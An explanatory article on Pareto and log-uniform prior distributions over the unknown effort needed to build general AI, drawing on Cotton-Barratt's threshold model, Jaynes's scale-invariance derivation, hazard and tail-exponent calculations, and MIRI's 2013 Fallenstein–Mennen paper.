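# Pareto and log-uniform priors over the unknown difficulty of building general AI

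## What does it mean to put a probability on an unknown difficulty?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People have tried to build one since the 1950s, and nobody knows how much work remains. One way to reason about this is to treat the total effort required as an unknown number, put a probability distribution over its possible values, and update that distribution as effort accumulates without success. The Pareto and log-uniform distributions are used most often for this, and both suit a forecaster who does not know even the rough scale of the task.

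The formal approach appeals partly because informal forecasts have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts often differed from one another by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put the event 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong used his own judgement to convert vague phrases and ranges into single years, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, if experts knew something useful about the date, we would expect their predictions to look different from those of non-experts.

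### The threshold model

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple model for such cases in an essay called *How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty, D, which is the total effort needed to solve it. Any total below D achieves nothing, and the problem is completely solved once the total reaches D, but we don't know the value of D.

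We can estimate the difficulty of some tasks fairly well before starting. Cotton-Barratt's example is giving a laptop to every child, which would be hard, but anyone could estimate its cost fairly well because the work is one known job repeated many times. Proofreading a 100,000-word book is similar. Some pages take more work than others, but the variation averages out over the whole book, so the estimate can be quite good.

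Cotton-Barratt argued that we don't know the difficulty of some problems even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and proving the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture dates from 1742, and computers have confirmed it for all numbers up to 4 × 10^18, according to *The Exceptional Set of the Goldbach Problem* (Bhowmik and Grimmelt, 2026). That checking doesn't show whether a proof is one good idea away or a century away. Such problems need to be solved only once, so there are no similar solved problems to average over.

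Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Managers estimate how long grind will take tolerably well; even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, tend to come out not absurdly far from the planned date. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, though they took its age as a hint that a proof was not imminent.

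In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The communities that maintain Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, confirmed the next day that it was formally valid, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported. Experts were still trying to understand its 17 million lines weeks later, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to stand until 2035. Only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that humans and AI might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved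 by AI* (2026). This single case can't show how often such guesses miss, especially since it made the news because it surprised people. But few open questions had received more expert attention, and people still had little idea of how large D was.

### Prior, posterior and hazard

A small example shows what the probabilities do. Take an invented research problem, with effort measured in person-years. A forecaster thinks it equally likely that the problem needs 1 to 10 person-years and that it needs 10 to 100, and for simplicity spreads each half evenly over its range. (All the figures in this example are arithmetic for illustration.)

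This starting spread of probability, fixed before anyone does any work, is called the prior. The lower range holds 50% of the probability and is 9 person-years wide, so each person-year in it gets 50/9, or about 5.6%. The upper range also holds 50% but is 90 person-years wide, so each person-year in it gets a tenth as much, about 0.56%.

The forecaster can use the prior to work out the chance that D exceeds any given amount d, written P(D > d). It is 100% at d = 1, 50% at d = 10 and zero at d = 100. This is also the chance, judged beforehand, that a team will spend d person-years and still have no solution.

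Now suppose that the team spends 4 person-years and fails. In the threshold model this rules out every value of D up to 4. The forecaster deletes that part of the prior and scales up the rest so that it again adds to 100%. In symbols, for any d above the effort z already spent,

P(D > d, given D > z) = P(D > d) / P(D > z).

The revised spread is the posterior. Of the original 100 points of probability, 83.3 remain after the deletion, with 33.3 between 4 and 10 person-years and 50 above 10. Dividing each by 83.3 gives a posterior of 40% on the lower range and 60% on the upper. Failure has moved the forecaster slightly toward thinking the problem is hard, raising the probability of the upper range from 50% to 60%.

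The hazard is the chance that the next small unit of effort, such as a person-year, brings success, given no success so far. It equals the prior probability that the difficulty falls within that unit, divided by the prior probability that the difficulty is greater than the effort already spent.

| Person-years spent without success | Chance beforehand that D exceeds this | Posterior, 1 to 10 / 10 to 100 | Hazard for the next person-year |
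|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% / 50% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 83% | 40% / 60% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% / 100% | 1.1% |
| 55 | 25% | 0% / 100% | 2.2% |

The hazard rises slowly within each range, because each unit of effort has the same prior probability, which is a growing share of the probability that remains. It drops sharply at 10 person-years because the forecaster divided the prior into crude blocks, and a smoother prior would make the decline there gradual. The hazard would still fall overall, since a problem that remains unsolved after 10 person-years of work is probably one of the harder ones.

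Cotton-Barratt noted that this kind of update requires us to be able to recognise success, which is harder than it sounds. In *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) claim to have settled the conjecture, while granting that it is officially still open and that people have already uploaded many unverified "proofs" of it. A forecaster who accepted any of these proofs would consider the problem solved and no longer need a posterior over its difficulty. General AI is hard to recognise because it is hard to define, so two people with the same prior may disagree about whether it has been built.

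The hazards in the table also depend only on the length of the failed search, and we often know more than that. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that someone can be uncertain about the difficulty of fusion by several factors of ten and still be almost certain that spending another $100 today won't achieve it, because we can see that the solution isn't that close.

### Why the axis should be logarithmic

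On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The first step is only a tenth as long as the second on an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal differences.

On an ordinary axis with one millimetre for each person-year, the lower range of the forecaster's prior is a tower 9 millimetres wide at the far left, and the upper range is a strip 9 centimetres long and a tenth as high. The two have the same area because the forecaster thinks them equally likely, but the picture looks like a confident forecast of a quick solution with a faint chance of delay. On a logarithmic axis, the two ranges have the same width and height, so the plot is a flat rectangle that makes their equal probability easy to see.

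A single "best estimate" misleads in a similar way. The average of this prior is about 30 person-years, but the chance that D lies between 20 and 40 is only 11%. Half of the probability lies below 10, and a few very large values pull the average up.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a rough test for whether someone is this ignorant about a problem. For every amount X, they should put at most 30% (an adjustable threshold) on D lying between X and 10X. The forecaster in the example puts 50% on a single factor of ten, so they fail the test and should count as fairly well informed. Passing requires a spread of more than three orders of magnitude, since three factors of ten can hold at most 90% of the probability. Cotton-Barratt expected the curve for such a problem to be smooth and broad on a logarithmic axis, and probably to have a single hump unless the forecaster has distinct ideas about how the solution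 might come. For someone with no idea of the scale at all, the same reasoning leads to a power law.

### What the model leaves out

Two equally able teams can work on the same problem and one may find the right idea early by luck, which a threshold model of difficulty can't capture. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) instead lets difficulty set the rate at which a valid approach succeeds, with lower rates for harder problems. The solver can't see which approaches are valid, so when one fails, the approach may be wrong or the problem may be hard. A solver may therefore sensibly return to an abandoned approach, which would never happen if the difficulty were known.

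Failure also affects the forecast differently in the two models. Ten failed units of effort rule out every D up to 10 in the threshold model, but they rule out no difficulty in the success-rate model. Suppose that a valid approach has a 20% chance of success per unit if the problem is easy and 2% if it is hard, and that the forecaster starts at even odds (again, invented numbers). After ten failures, the chance that the problem is easy falls to about 12%.

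The difference between a hard problem and an unlucky search matters less if the only goal is a forecast. D can stand for the total effort spent by the time success arrives, so that the distribution over D covers both. The forecast then doesn't show whether difficulty or bad luck caused a delay, and that matters to someone deciding what to try next.

A model with a single threshold of difficulty has trouble representing partial success. In another essay of the series, *Theory Behind Logarithmic Returns*, Cotton-Barratt considered fields made up of many separate problems. In one toy case, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and have solved 58 after 1,000 units of effort. Progress in such a field is gradual, and he recommended the single-threshold model for areas where one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest. It is debatable whether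 general AI is such an area, since a system that does only some cognitive tasks well can already be valuable. He also warned against inferring too much from early progress on parts of a problem, because one remaining part may account for nearly all of the difficulty.

Effort also varies in quality, and the Riemann proof is an awkward case. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, after everyone else had failed for 167 years. If effort is measured in calendar years, those six weeks add almost nothing to the total.

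Cotton-Barratt granted that resources are not all alike and that solvers can be lucky or unlucky. He still treated the difficulty D as fixed, because he believed that allowing for these things would not change our expectations by much, and he left a fuller check for later. In a follow-up, *Estimating Cost-Effectiveness for Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, he guessed, without measurements, that his modelling assumptions would usually put the estimates off by a factor of perhaps two or three. That error is tolerable when the uncertainty about D spans a factor of a thousand, because a factor of three is only about a sixth of that range on a logarithmic scale. When people already know D to within a factor of five, a factor of three would cover most of the range, and the model would be a poor choice.

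The model also assumes that D is finite, so enough effort always succeeds. This is false for problems with no solution, such as building a perpetual motion machine. Cotton-Barratt dealt with such cases by multiplying by a separate factor, p, for the likelihood of eventual success. If the forecaster in the example thought the invented problem was only 80% likely to have a solution, the chance of success within 10 person-years would drop from 50% to 40%. Likewise, a probability distribution over D for general AI describes how hard the problem is if it is possible at all, and the chance that it is impossible must be judged separately.

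## Why does not knowing the scale lead to a power law?

A forecaster who has no idea how hard a problem is might spread probability evenly over the possible answers, but the result then depends on how they list the answers. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996), a review of methods for choosing priors, illustrates this with an old example about the star Sirius. An even split gives life in orbit around Sirius a probability of 1/2 if the options are life and no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets.

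The same problem arises with effort. An even spread over all amounts from 1 to 1,000 person-years puts about 90% of the probability above 100 person-years, while an even spread over the logarithm of the amount puts only a third there. Either could seem neutral. The usual argument for the logarithmic spread is that if a forecaster knows nothing about the scale of a problem, it should make no difference whether they count effort in person-years or person-months.

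### Two forecasters with different units

The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned this idea into a derivation in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He started from the consistency rule that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He then defined complete ignorance of a scale as a state of knowledge that a change of scale leaves unchanged. If the problem looks different to you after such a change, you must already have known something about its scale.

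In his example, two observers see events happen at random at an unknown rate, and their watches run at different speeds. The events are the same for both, so their beliefs about the rate must agree once we convert one watch's time into the other's. Neither has any idea of the time scale, so they must also describe their beliefs with the same function, and only one function meets both requirements.

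The steps are the same for difficulty. Suppose that one forecaster counts in person-years and a colleague counts in person-months. Let f(d) be the forecaster's probability density, meaning the probability per person-year at a difficulty of d person-years. The colleague's number for the same difficulty is 12d, and each of the colleague's units is a twelfth as large, so a matching belief has a density of f(d)/12 at 12d. If neither knows anything about the scale, the colleague's density must also be the function f, which gives f(12d) = f(d)/12. Nothing is special about 12, so for every multiplier q

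f(d) = q × f(qd).

Setting d = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. The density is therefore proportional to 1/d.

With this density, the weight between two difficulties a and b is ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm, so it depends only on the ratio of b to a. The range from 1 to 10 person-months gets as much weight as the range from 1 to 10 person-years, or from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years. This is the log-uniform distribution, but without lower and upper limits yet.

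The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended the same 1/d rule decades earlier for unknown positive quantities, most often a standard deviation. According to Kass and Wasserman, his chief reason was that the rule keeps its form whether it is applied to the standard deviation or its square. Jaynes called this a step in the right direction but thought Jeffreys had the wrong justification, because being positive isn't enough. For example, the formula μ = σ − 1/σ pairs every point μ on an infinite line with one positive number σ, but a uniform distribution over μ does not give a 1/σ distribution over σ. The rule holds when the unknown is a scale, so that changing the unit produces an equivalent problem. Difficulty in person-years meets this condition if the other unit is a fixed multiple of a person-year, but not all units of effort are fixed multiples of each other.

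The result doesn't carry over to an unknown probability, such as the chance that a problem has a solution at all, because a probability runs from 0 to 1 and has no unit to change. For this case Jaynes imagined a population with conflicting beliefs about whether some event will happen. If everyone receives the same new evidence, it multiplies each person's odds by the same factor, much as a change of unit multiplies each person's d. He took a population to be completely ignorant if such evidence leaves the overall spread of beliefs unchanged, which requires a spread that is uniform in the logarithm of the odds. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses this distribution, between a lower and an upper bound, in one of its models of how likely civilisations are to reach a very good future. It notes that a uniform distribution over the probability itself would make a chance below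 1 in 10,000 about a thousand times less plausible than a chance between 45% and 55%.

### Keeping only the form

Jaynes required the two forecasters to use the same function, including the constant in front. Kass and Wasserman describe a weaker requirement. If the forecasters only need to reach the same conclusions once they have some evidence, their priors can differ by a constant factor, because that factor cancels when we compare the weights of two ranges of difficulty. Kass and Wasserman add that many more priors meet this requirement.

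For difficulty, the priors that pass are the power laws. Suppose that multiplying the difficulty by ten always multiplies the density by the same factor r, wherever we start. Going from 1 to 100 then multiplies it by r², and going from 1 to 1,000 multiplies it by r³. If the density behaves like this for every multiplier, and not only for ten, and has no jumps, it must be a power of d:

f(d) is proportional to d^−(1+α).

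The number α is the tail exponent. (Many texts instead quote the exponent of the density, which is larger by one.) If the forecaster and the colleague both adopt this rule with α = 0.5, their weights differ by the same factor of about 0.29 at every difficulty, so they agree on which difficulties are more likely.

The exponent α means that each factor of ten gets 10^−α times the weight of the one below it. At α = 0 all of them get equal weight, which is Jaynes's answer. At α = 0.5 each gets about a third as much as the one below, and at α = 1 a tenth as much. Even α = −1, the uniform distribution over person-years, meets the weaker requirement, though it gives each factor of ten 10 times as much weight as the one below. The weaker requirement therefore determines the family of distributions but not which member to use.

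The argument for the strict version is that any α above zero leans toward easy problems, and a forecaster who knows nothing has no obvious reason to do so. Jeffreys's test of squaring the quantity also supports α = 0. If D follows a power law with exponent α, then D² follows one with exponent α/2, so the exponent stays the same only when α is zero.

The argument for the weaker version is that the constant means nothing here, because the weights have no finite total to compare it with, as the next steps show. Two forecasters who use the same α but different constants therefore agree on everything they could ever check. This seems right if only the unit changes. However, the weaker version doesn't determine α, which has to come from somewhere else. *Invariant Prior Distributions* (Hartigan, 1964) similarly found that arguments of this type rarely determine a prior exactly.

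In his early work, Jeffreys held that a given body of evidence justifies exactly one probability. Later, according to Kass and Wasserman, he thought of priors as conventions that scientists could agree on, as they agree on units of measurement. When the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had defined "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?"

### Where the totals become infinite

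Probabilities have to add up to 100%, and power laws over all positive numbers don't add up to anything. For any α other than zero, the weight between difficulties a and b is

(a^−α − b^−α) / α,

and for α = 0 it is ln(b/a).

If α = 0.5, all the difficulties above 1 person-year have a combined weight of 2, so the weight at the high end is finite. But the range from 0.01 to 1 has a weight of 18, the range from 0.0001 to 1 has a weight of 198, and the total grows without limit as the lower end approaches zero. The same happens for every α above zero. At α = 0, the weight is infinite at both ends, because each further factor of ten in either direction adds another 2.3. At negative α, the high end has infinite weight.

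Statisticians call this kind of weighting an improper prior. Before any work begins, it cannot give the probability that D exceeds 10 person-years, because calculating it would require dividing by infinity. Jaynes explained that the infinities arise because complete ignorance is an idealisation. In practice, people always know something about the scale, since nobody would regard a practical problem as unchanged if its dimensions went from atomic to galactic. He argued that the form of the prior still holds within the range where they are ignorant.

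A record of failure can remove the infinity at the low end. Suppose that people have spent z units of effort without success. In the threshold model this deletes every difficulty up to z, which is where the weight was infinite for positive α. What remains has a finite weight of z^−α/α. Dividing the weight above d by the weight above z gives

P(D > d, given D > z) = (z/d)^α.

This is the Pareto distribution. The posterior is a probability distribution even though the prior is not. Cutting the prior off at any minimum effort below z would give the same posterior.

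The same step doesn't rescue the log-uniform, because the weight above z is still infinite when α = 0. It needs an upper cutoff y, the effort by which the problem will certainly have given way if it can be solved at all. With that cutoff,

P(D > d, given D > z) = ln(y/d) / ln(y/z).

The ratio y/z is the same in any unit, so the two forecasters still agree. But choosing y means claiming to know something about the scale, and no symmetry argument can determine y.

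Making y enormous does not avoid the issue. If y is a million times z, the chance of success within the next factor of ten is one in six. If y is 10^60 times z, it is one in sixty, and with no cutoff it shrinks to zero for any finite amount of further work. Kass and Wasserman argue more generally that the use of an improper prior is not the main source of trouble in practice. When an improper prior leads to a badly behaved posterior, they take this as a sign that the problem itself is hard and that a very spread-out proper prior will probably run into similar difficulties. They also consider it dangerous to rely on any default prior when data are scarce. A forecaster with one unsolved problem and one number, z, has almost no data, so the posterior mostly reflects the prior.

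### Hazards and doublings

Both distributions have simple formulas once z units of effort have failed.

| | Pareto | Log-uniform with upper cutoff y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that D exceeds d | (z/d)^α | ln(y/d) / ln(y/z) |
| Hazard per unit of effort | α/z | 1 / (z ln(y/z)) |
| Chance that the next doubling of total effort succeeds | 1 − 2^−α | ln 2 / ln(y/z) |
| Median of D | 2^(1/α) × z | √(yz) |

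The hazard has z in the denominator in both cases. With a Pareto distribution, the chance of success from one more person-year is a tenth as large after 100 person-years without success as it was after 10. The person-year is as useful as before, but we now know that the problem takes more than 100 person-years, rather than just more than 10, so one person-year is a smaller part of it.

Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success per doubling of effort stays constant. Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect* that, at α = 1, the further effort needed to halve the chance of continued failure always equals the effort already spent. Ord is describing how some things that have lasted a long time, such as books in print, tend to last a long time more, but the same mathematics applies if "lasting" means "remaining unsolved".

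The log-uniform differs because it has an upper limit, y. If y is 1,000 times the effort spent so far, the next doubling of effort has a 10% chance of success. If the problem is still unsolved when y is 100 times the effort spent, the chance per doubling rises to 15%, and at 10 times it is 30%. The hazard per unit of effort falls until z reaches about 37% of y (y divided by e, the base of natural logarithms), then climbs steeply. (These and the other unattributed figures below are illustrative calculations from the formulas.) The late rise comes entirely from the cutoff, so a forecaster who chose y as a rough guess, and would raise it if the problem were still unsolved near y, shouldn't take the rise seriously.

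α also measures the return on effort. Under a standard definition given by Forethought, tractability is the share of the remaining problem that some extra work solves, divided by the proportional increase in total effort. If we take the remaining problem to be the chance that nobody has solved it yet, the tractability of a Pareto-distributed problem is exactly α at every stage. With α = 0.5, raising total effort by 1% reduces that chance by about 0.5% of its current value. For the log-uniform, tractability is 1/ln(y/z).

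### How widely does a Pareto distribution spread?

A Pareto distribution expresses great uncertainty about D only when α is small. The probability that D lies within the first factor of ten, between z and 10z, is 1 − 10^−α.

| α | Next doubling | Between z and 10z | Between z and 100z | Between z and 1,000z | Median of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | 37% | 50% | 1,024 z |
| 0.155 | 10% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 88 z |
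| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 90% | 97% | 4 z |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 2 z |

At α = 1, a forecaster is 90% sure that the problem needs between one and ten times the effort so far. They still take extreme outcomes more seriously than someone with a bell curve would, since they leave a 1% chance that it needs more than 100 times the effort so far. But they can't claim to have no idea how hard the problem is. Only a small α spreads the probability over many orders of magnitude.

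Cotton-Barratt's test, that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability, sets a numerical limit for "small". In a Pareto distribution, the first factor of ten always holds the most probability, because each later one holds 10^−α times as much as the one before. The distribution therefore passes if 1 − 10^−α is at most 0.30, which requires α to be at most about 0.155. A log-uniform distribution gives every factor of ten the same share, so it passes if it covers at least 3.33 of them, which requires y to be at least about 2,150 times the starting effort.

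The limits depend heavily on the threshold. At 20%, α must be below about 0.097, or the log-uniform must cover at least five factors of ten. At 50%, α must be below about 0.30, or the log-uniform must cover at least two. An α of 1 is far above the limit in every case.

Few people have an intuition for α, but they may have one for how much work remains. Ord converts one into the other with α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q), where the median remaining effort is always q times the effort already spent. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of success by the time total effort has doubled has q = 1 and α = 1. Someone who thinks an even chance would take a tenfold increase has q = 9 and α = 0.30. Passing the 30% test requires q to be about 87, so after ten person-years of failure the forecaster must think it as likely as not that the problem needs more than another 870. That is a strong belief, and many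 people who call themselves completely uncertain would probably hesitate over it. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would find it easier to estimate the width of a log-uniform range than a tail exponent, because the width is closer to how they think.

Failure also affects the two families differently. A Pareto distribution that passes the test keeps passing it, because learning that D exceeds a larger z only moves the distribution's starting point and leaves α unchanged. A log-uniform distribution gets narrower. If y is 10,000 times the starting effort, each factor of ten holds 25% and the distribution passes, but once total effort has grown about 4.6-fold without success, the remaining range is too narrow and it fails. This isn't a fault in the distribution, because Cotton-Barratt meant the test to apply to what people believed before starting work, and people do learn something about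 the scale from years of failure when there is a firm upper limit.

### Why the average can be infinite

When α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite mean. The mean of D equals z plus the chance that D exceeds x, added up over all x above z. At α = 1 that chance is z/x, so the range from z to 10z adds 2.3z to the mean. Each further factor of ten adds another 2.3z, so the total grows without limit. At α = 0.5 the successive contributions get larger, from 4.3z to 13.7z to 43z. The contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum only when α is above 1, and the mean is then αz/(α − 1), or 2z at α = 2.

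A forecaster can assign an infinite mean and still expect the problem to be solved eventually. At α = 1 the median is 2z, so there is an even chance of success by the time total effort has doubled. Ord prefers to describe such distributions by their medians because the median exists for every positive α. But when the mean is infinite, nobody can budget for the expected cost of solving the problem or weigh that cost against an expected benefit. This limit applies to every Pareto distribution that passes the 30% test, since each has an α far below 1.

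The log-uniform has a finite mean, (y − z)/ln(y/z), but the mean depends heavily on the cutoff y. If y is 1,000 times z, the mean is about 145z and the median about 32z. If y is 10,000 times z, the mean is about 1,086z and the median 100z. Neither the mean nor the median is a reliable forecast if y was a guess. The same tenfold increase in y lowers the hazard by only a quarter.

### Beliefs that are only locally flat

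Cotton-Barratt offered the Pareto distribution as a starting point for someone who understands essentially nothing about a problem, not as a description of anyone's actual beliefs. Most people know a little more. For instance, they can often rule out success in the next minute of work, but the Pareto distribution always gives it a real chance. Real beliefs also combine many small pieces of evidence, so he doubted that anyone could write down the true distribution.

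He made a weaker claim instead, that the beliefs are locally log-uniform. He expected them to form a broad, smooth curve on a logarithmic axis, and such a curve is nearly level over any short stretch, which makes it approximately log-uniform there. The curve can't be level everywhere, or the total probability would be infinite, so he replaced it with a box between a low difficulty x and a high difficulty y. In the example he drew, the box was crude, but over the central part of the range it was never wrong by much more than a factor of two.

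If the Pareto and the log-uniform are both wide enough to pass the 30% test, they give similar chances of success from the next unit of effort. At the edge of the test, the hazard is 0.155/z for the Pareto and 0.130/z for the log-uniform. They differ more over much larger amounts of work, because the log-uniform has an upper limit on difficulty and the Pareto doesn't.

### Logarithmic returns to effort

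With the box, the chance that total effort z will have solved the problem, judged before anyone starts, is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Under a log-uniform prior, a problem that might need anything from 1 to 1,000 person-years has a 33% chance of being solved within 10 person-years and a 67% chance within 100. Every doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points, so the last 900 person-years add only as much as the 9 between 1 and 10. Cotton-Barratt called this pattern logarithmic returns. Returns diminish faster under a Pareto distribution. With α = 0.5, the first three doublings from the minimum effort add 29, 21 and 15 points to the chance of success, as estimated before work begins.

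With logarithmic returns, one more unit of effort has a k/z chance of success, where z is the effort spent so far and k changes slowly. A unit of effort is therefore more likely to solve a problem on which people have spent little than an equally uncertain one on which they have spent a lot. Cotton-Barratt worked out in his follow-up essay that k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time total effort reaches y. He pointed out that the guess about difficulty affects k only through a logarithm, so errors in it don't matter very much.

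In his rough estimate for nuclear fusion, for example, he supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have put in 100 times the resources spent so far. If funding grows at a steady rate, these guesses imply a benefit of about $22 for each extra dollar. Replacing 100 with 10,000 doubles the logarithm and cuts the benefit to about $11. The other inputs matter more, since a hundredfold error in the annual benefit would change the answer by the same factor.

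If steady growth in funding raises total effort by a fixed percentage every year, total effort always takes the same number of years to double. Each doubling adds the same chance of success in this model, so the chance, judged from today, is equal for every year until the end of the box. With 10% growth and a box that ends at 100 times today's total, the chance is about 2% a year for 48 years.

The box fails when we know something definite about one end of the range. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of sending people to other stars, which is necessarily so hard that current efforts haven't reached the lower edge of the box, so an extra dollar today has almost no chance of finishing the job. In his earlier essay he described a problem that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort. Success before 1,000 units is impossible, and the probability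 may bunch up just above that point. In the opposite case, people already know a slow but sure method that takes 100,000 units and are looking for a faster one. Returns are roughly logarithmic at first, but a large share of the probability sits in a spike at 100,000.

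## What did the 2013 MIRI paper argue?

In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, released *Predicting AGI*, a working paper by Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a student at UC Berkeley. The paper applies the Pareto distribution to general AI and justifies it in three ways: by dimensional analysis, by a link to stable distributions, and by a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its record so far. These justifications need different assumptions, and only the one based on Laplace's rule gives a value for α.

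### Forecasting the taxi, not the take-off

According to MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced the work and quotes its introduction, Fallenstein and Mennen forecast when we will have a clear idea of how much more progress general AI requires, rather than when general AI will arrive. They compared this to predicting when a plane "will start taxiing to the runway" instead of when it will take off.

A scale-free distribution suits a discovery that shows researchers how far they have to go better than it suits general AI itself. The distribution describes someone who can't tell whether an event is a month or a century away. In 2013, the best systems were plainly not about to match humans at every cognitive task, so people knew that the chance of general AI within the month was practically zero. As Cotton-Barratt noted, a Pareto distribution can't express this. The discovery, however, could come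 at almost any time.

Tom Davidson gives a more general version of the same reason in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. When an event has clear precursors that haven't happened yet, we can rule it out for the near future. For example, he thinks such a prior would be useless for predicting when people will colonise Mars, but might be useful for predicting when we will see unambiguous signs of the colonisation date. He credits Fallenstein with taking this approach to general AI.

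The taxi moment, when people have a "clear idea of how much further progress is needed", can't come after general AI, because anyone who has built it knows that no further progress is needed. It could come long before, because the clear idea might be that 200 years of work remain.

The start of the taxi, when researchers have a clear idea of how to build general AI, is also harder to recognise than general AI itself. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of old predictions includes many experts who were willing to give a date, and the poor record of those dates suggests that experts can be confident without having a clear idea. Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast assumes that the taxi has not started, so people who disagree about that will disagree about whether the forecast still applies.

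### Elapsed time as the only time scale

Dimensional analysis, a method from physics, relies on the fact that a formula's units must balance, which often limits the form the formula can take. A probability has no units, so a formula for it can contain times only as ratios of one time to another.

Let D be the total number of years from the start of the count to the taxi moment, and suppose that z years have passed without it. We want the chance that D exceeds some larger number of years, d. If we know of no other time that bears on the question, the only ratio available is d/z, so

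P(D > d, given D > z) = g(d/z)

for some unknown function g. After 10 years of waiting, the chance of still waiting at 20 years must be the same as the chance, after 50 years, of still waiting at 100. Both are g(2).

Consistency under updating determines the rest. To wait from year 10 to year 40, we must first wait from year 10 to year 20 and then from year 20 to year 40. Each of these is a doubling, so g(4) = g(2) × g(2). The same reasoning works for any two ratios u and v, which gives the equation

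g(uv) = g(u) × g(v).

If g(2) is 0.5, then g(4) is 0.25, g(8) is 0.125 and g(√2) is about 0.71. Repeating this fills in as many ratios as we like. The chance of a long wait can never be greater than the chance of a shorter one, so g can't jump around between those points, and the only solutions that let the taxi start at all are

g(u) = u^−α, with α above zero.

Putting d/z back in place of u gives (z/d)^α, which is the Pareto distribution.

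This argument is shorter than the one that uses two forecasters with different units. It also avoids an infinite total, because every step is about a forecaster who has already waited z years. Like the other argument, it doesn't determine α, since any fixed value of g(2) between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation.

The argument depends on having no second time scale. An exponential distribution has a constant hazard, and a hazard of 2% a year, for example, implies a time scale of 50 years. A normal distribution has two time scales, its mean and its standard deviation. A log-uniform distribution with an upper cutoff also introduces a time scale, and the chance then depends on y/z as well as d/z. If a forecaster thinks that the doubling time of computing power or the length of a research career matters, that is also a second scale, and the equation no longer follows.

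Davidson objects that we always know one such scale, even if only vaguely. At α = 1, a forecaster who has seen one year of failed work gives a 50% chance of success in the following year, and one who has seen 30 years of failure gives a 50% chance of success in the next 30. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed within a few years, so we should have guessed before anyone tried that general AI would be hard. Davidson therefore finds the 30-year figure much easier to accept than the one-year figure.

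The objection applies to the early years because the derivation uses the same g at every elapsed time, including the day after the start. If we require the equation to hold only after, say, 50 years, the power law still follows from then on. Davidson accepts this, and thinks the scale-free form is reasonable once a problem has taken much more effort than we first expected, because past failure is then our main reason for doubt. But he doubted that general AI had reached that stage, so he gave little weight to Pareto-like forecasts for the next few decades.

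### Adding up heavy-tailed stages

A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. For example, if two independent delays each follow a normal distribution, so does their total. Every stable distribution other than the normal has at least one tail that falls as a power law, with an exponent α below 2.

These distributions matter because of an extension of the central limit theorem. If we add up many independent quantities drawn from the same distribution, and their total (after shifting and rescaling) approaches a fixed shape, that shape must be a stable distribution. This suggests a reason to expect a power law for AI. Suppose researchers must get through many stages, one after another, before they know how much work remains. If the length of each stage has a heavy tail, the total length does too.

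The tail survives because one very long stage can outweigh everything else. For n independent stages and a very large d,

P(total exceeds d) ≈ n × P(a single stage exceeds d).

With ten stages, the chance of an extreme delay is about ten times the chance for one stage, but it falls at the same rate as d increases, so α doesn't change. At α = 0.5, the total is on average only about twice as long as the longest stage, however many stages there are. (Unless a source is named, the figures here and below are illustrative calculations.)

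A proofreader's time per page averages out over a book because no single page can take a year. But if a single stage of research can take a century, adding more stages doesn't make their lengths average out. Cotton-Barratt warns of the same effect, that one sub-problem may account for nearly all of the difficulty.

The argument assumes that the individual stages have heavy tails, so it is circular as a free-standing case for the Pareto distribution. Adding stages preserves a heavy tail but doesn't create one. For example, if there are 25 independent stages, each with an average length of 4 years and a standard deviation of 4 years, the ordinary central limit theorem gives a roughly normal total with a mean of about 100 years and a standard deviation of 20.

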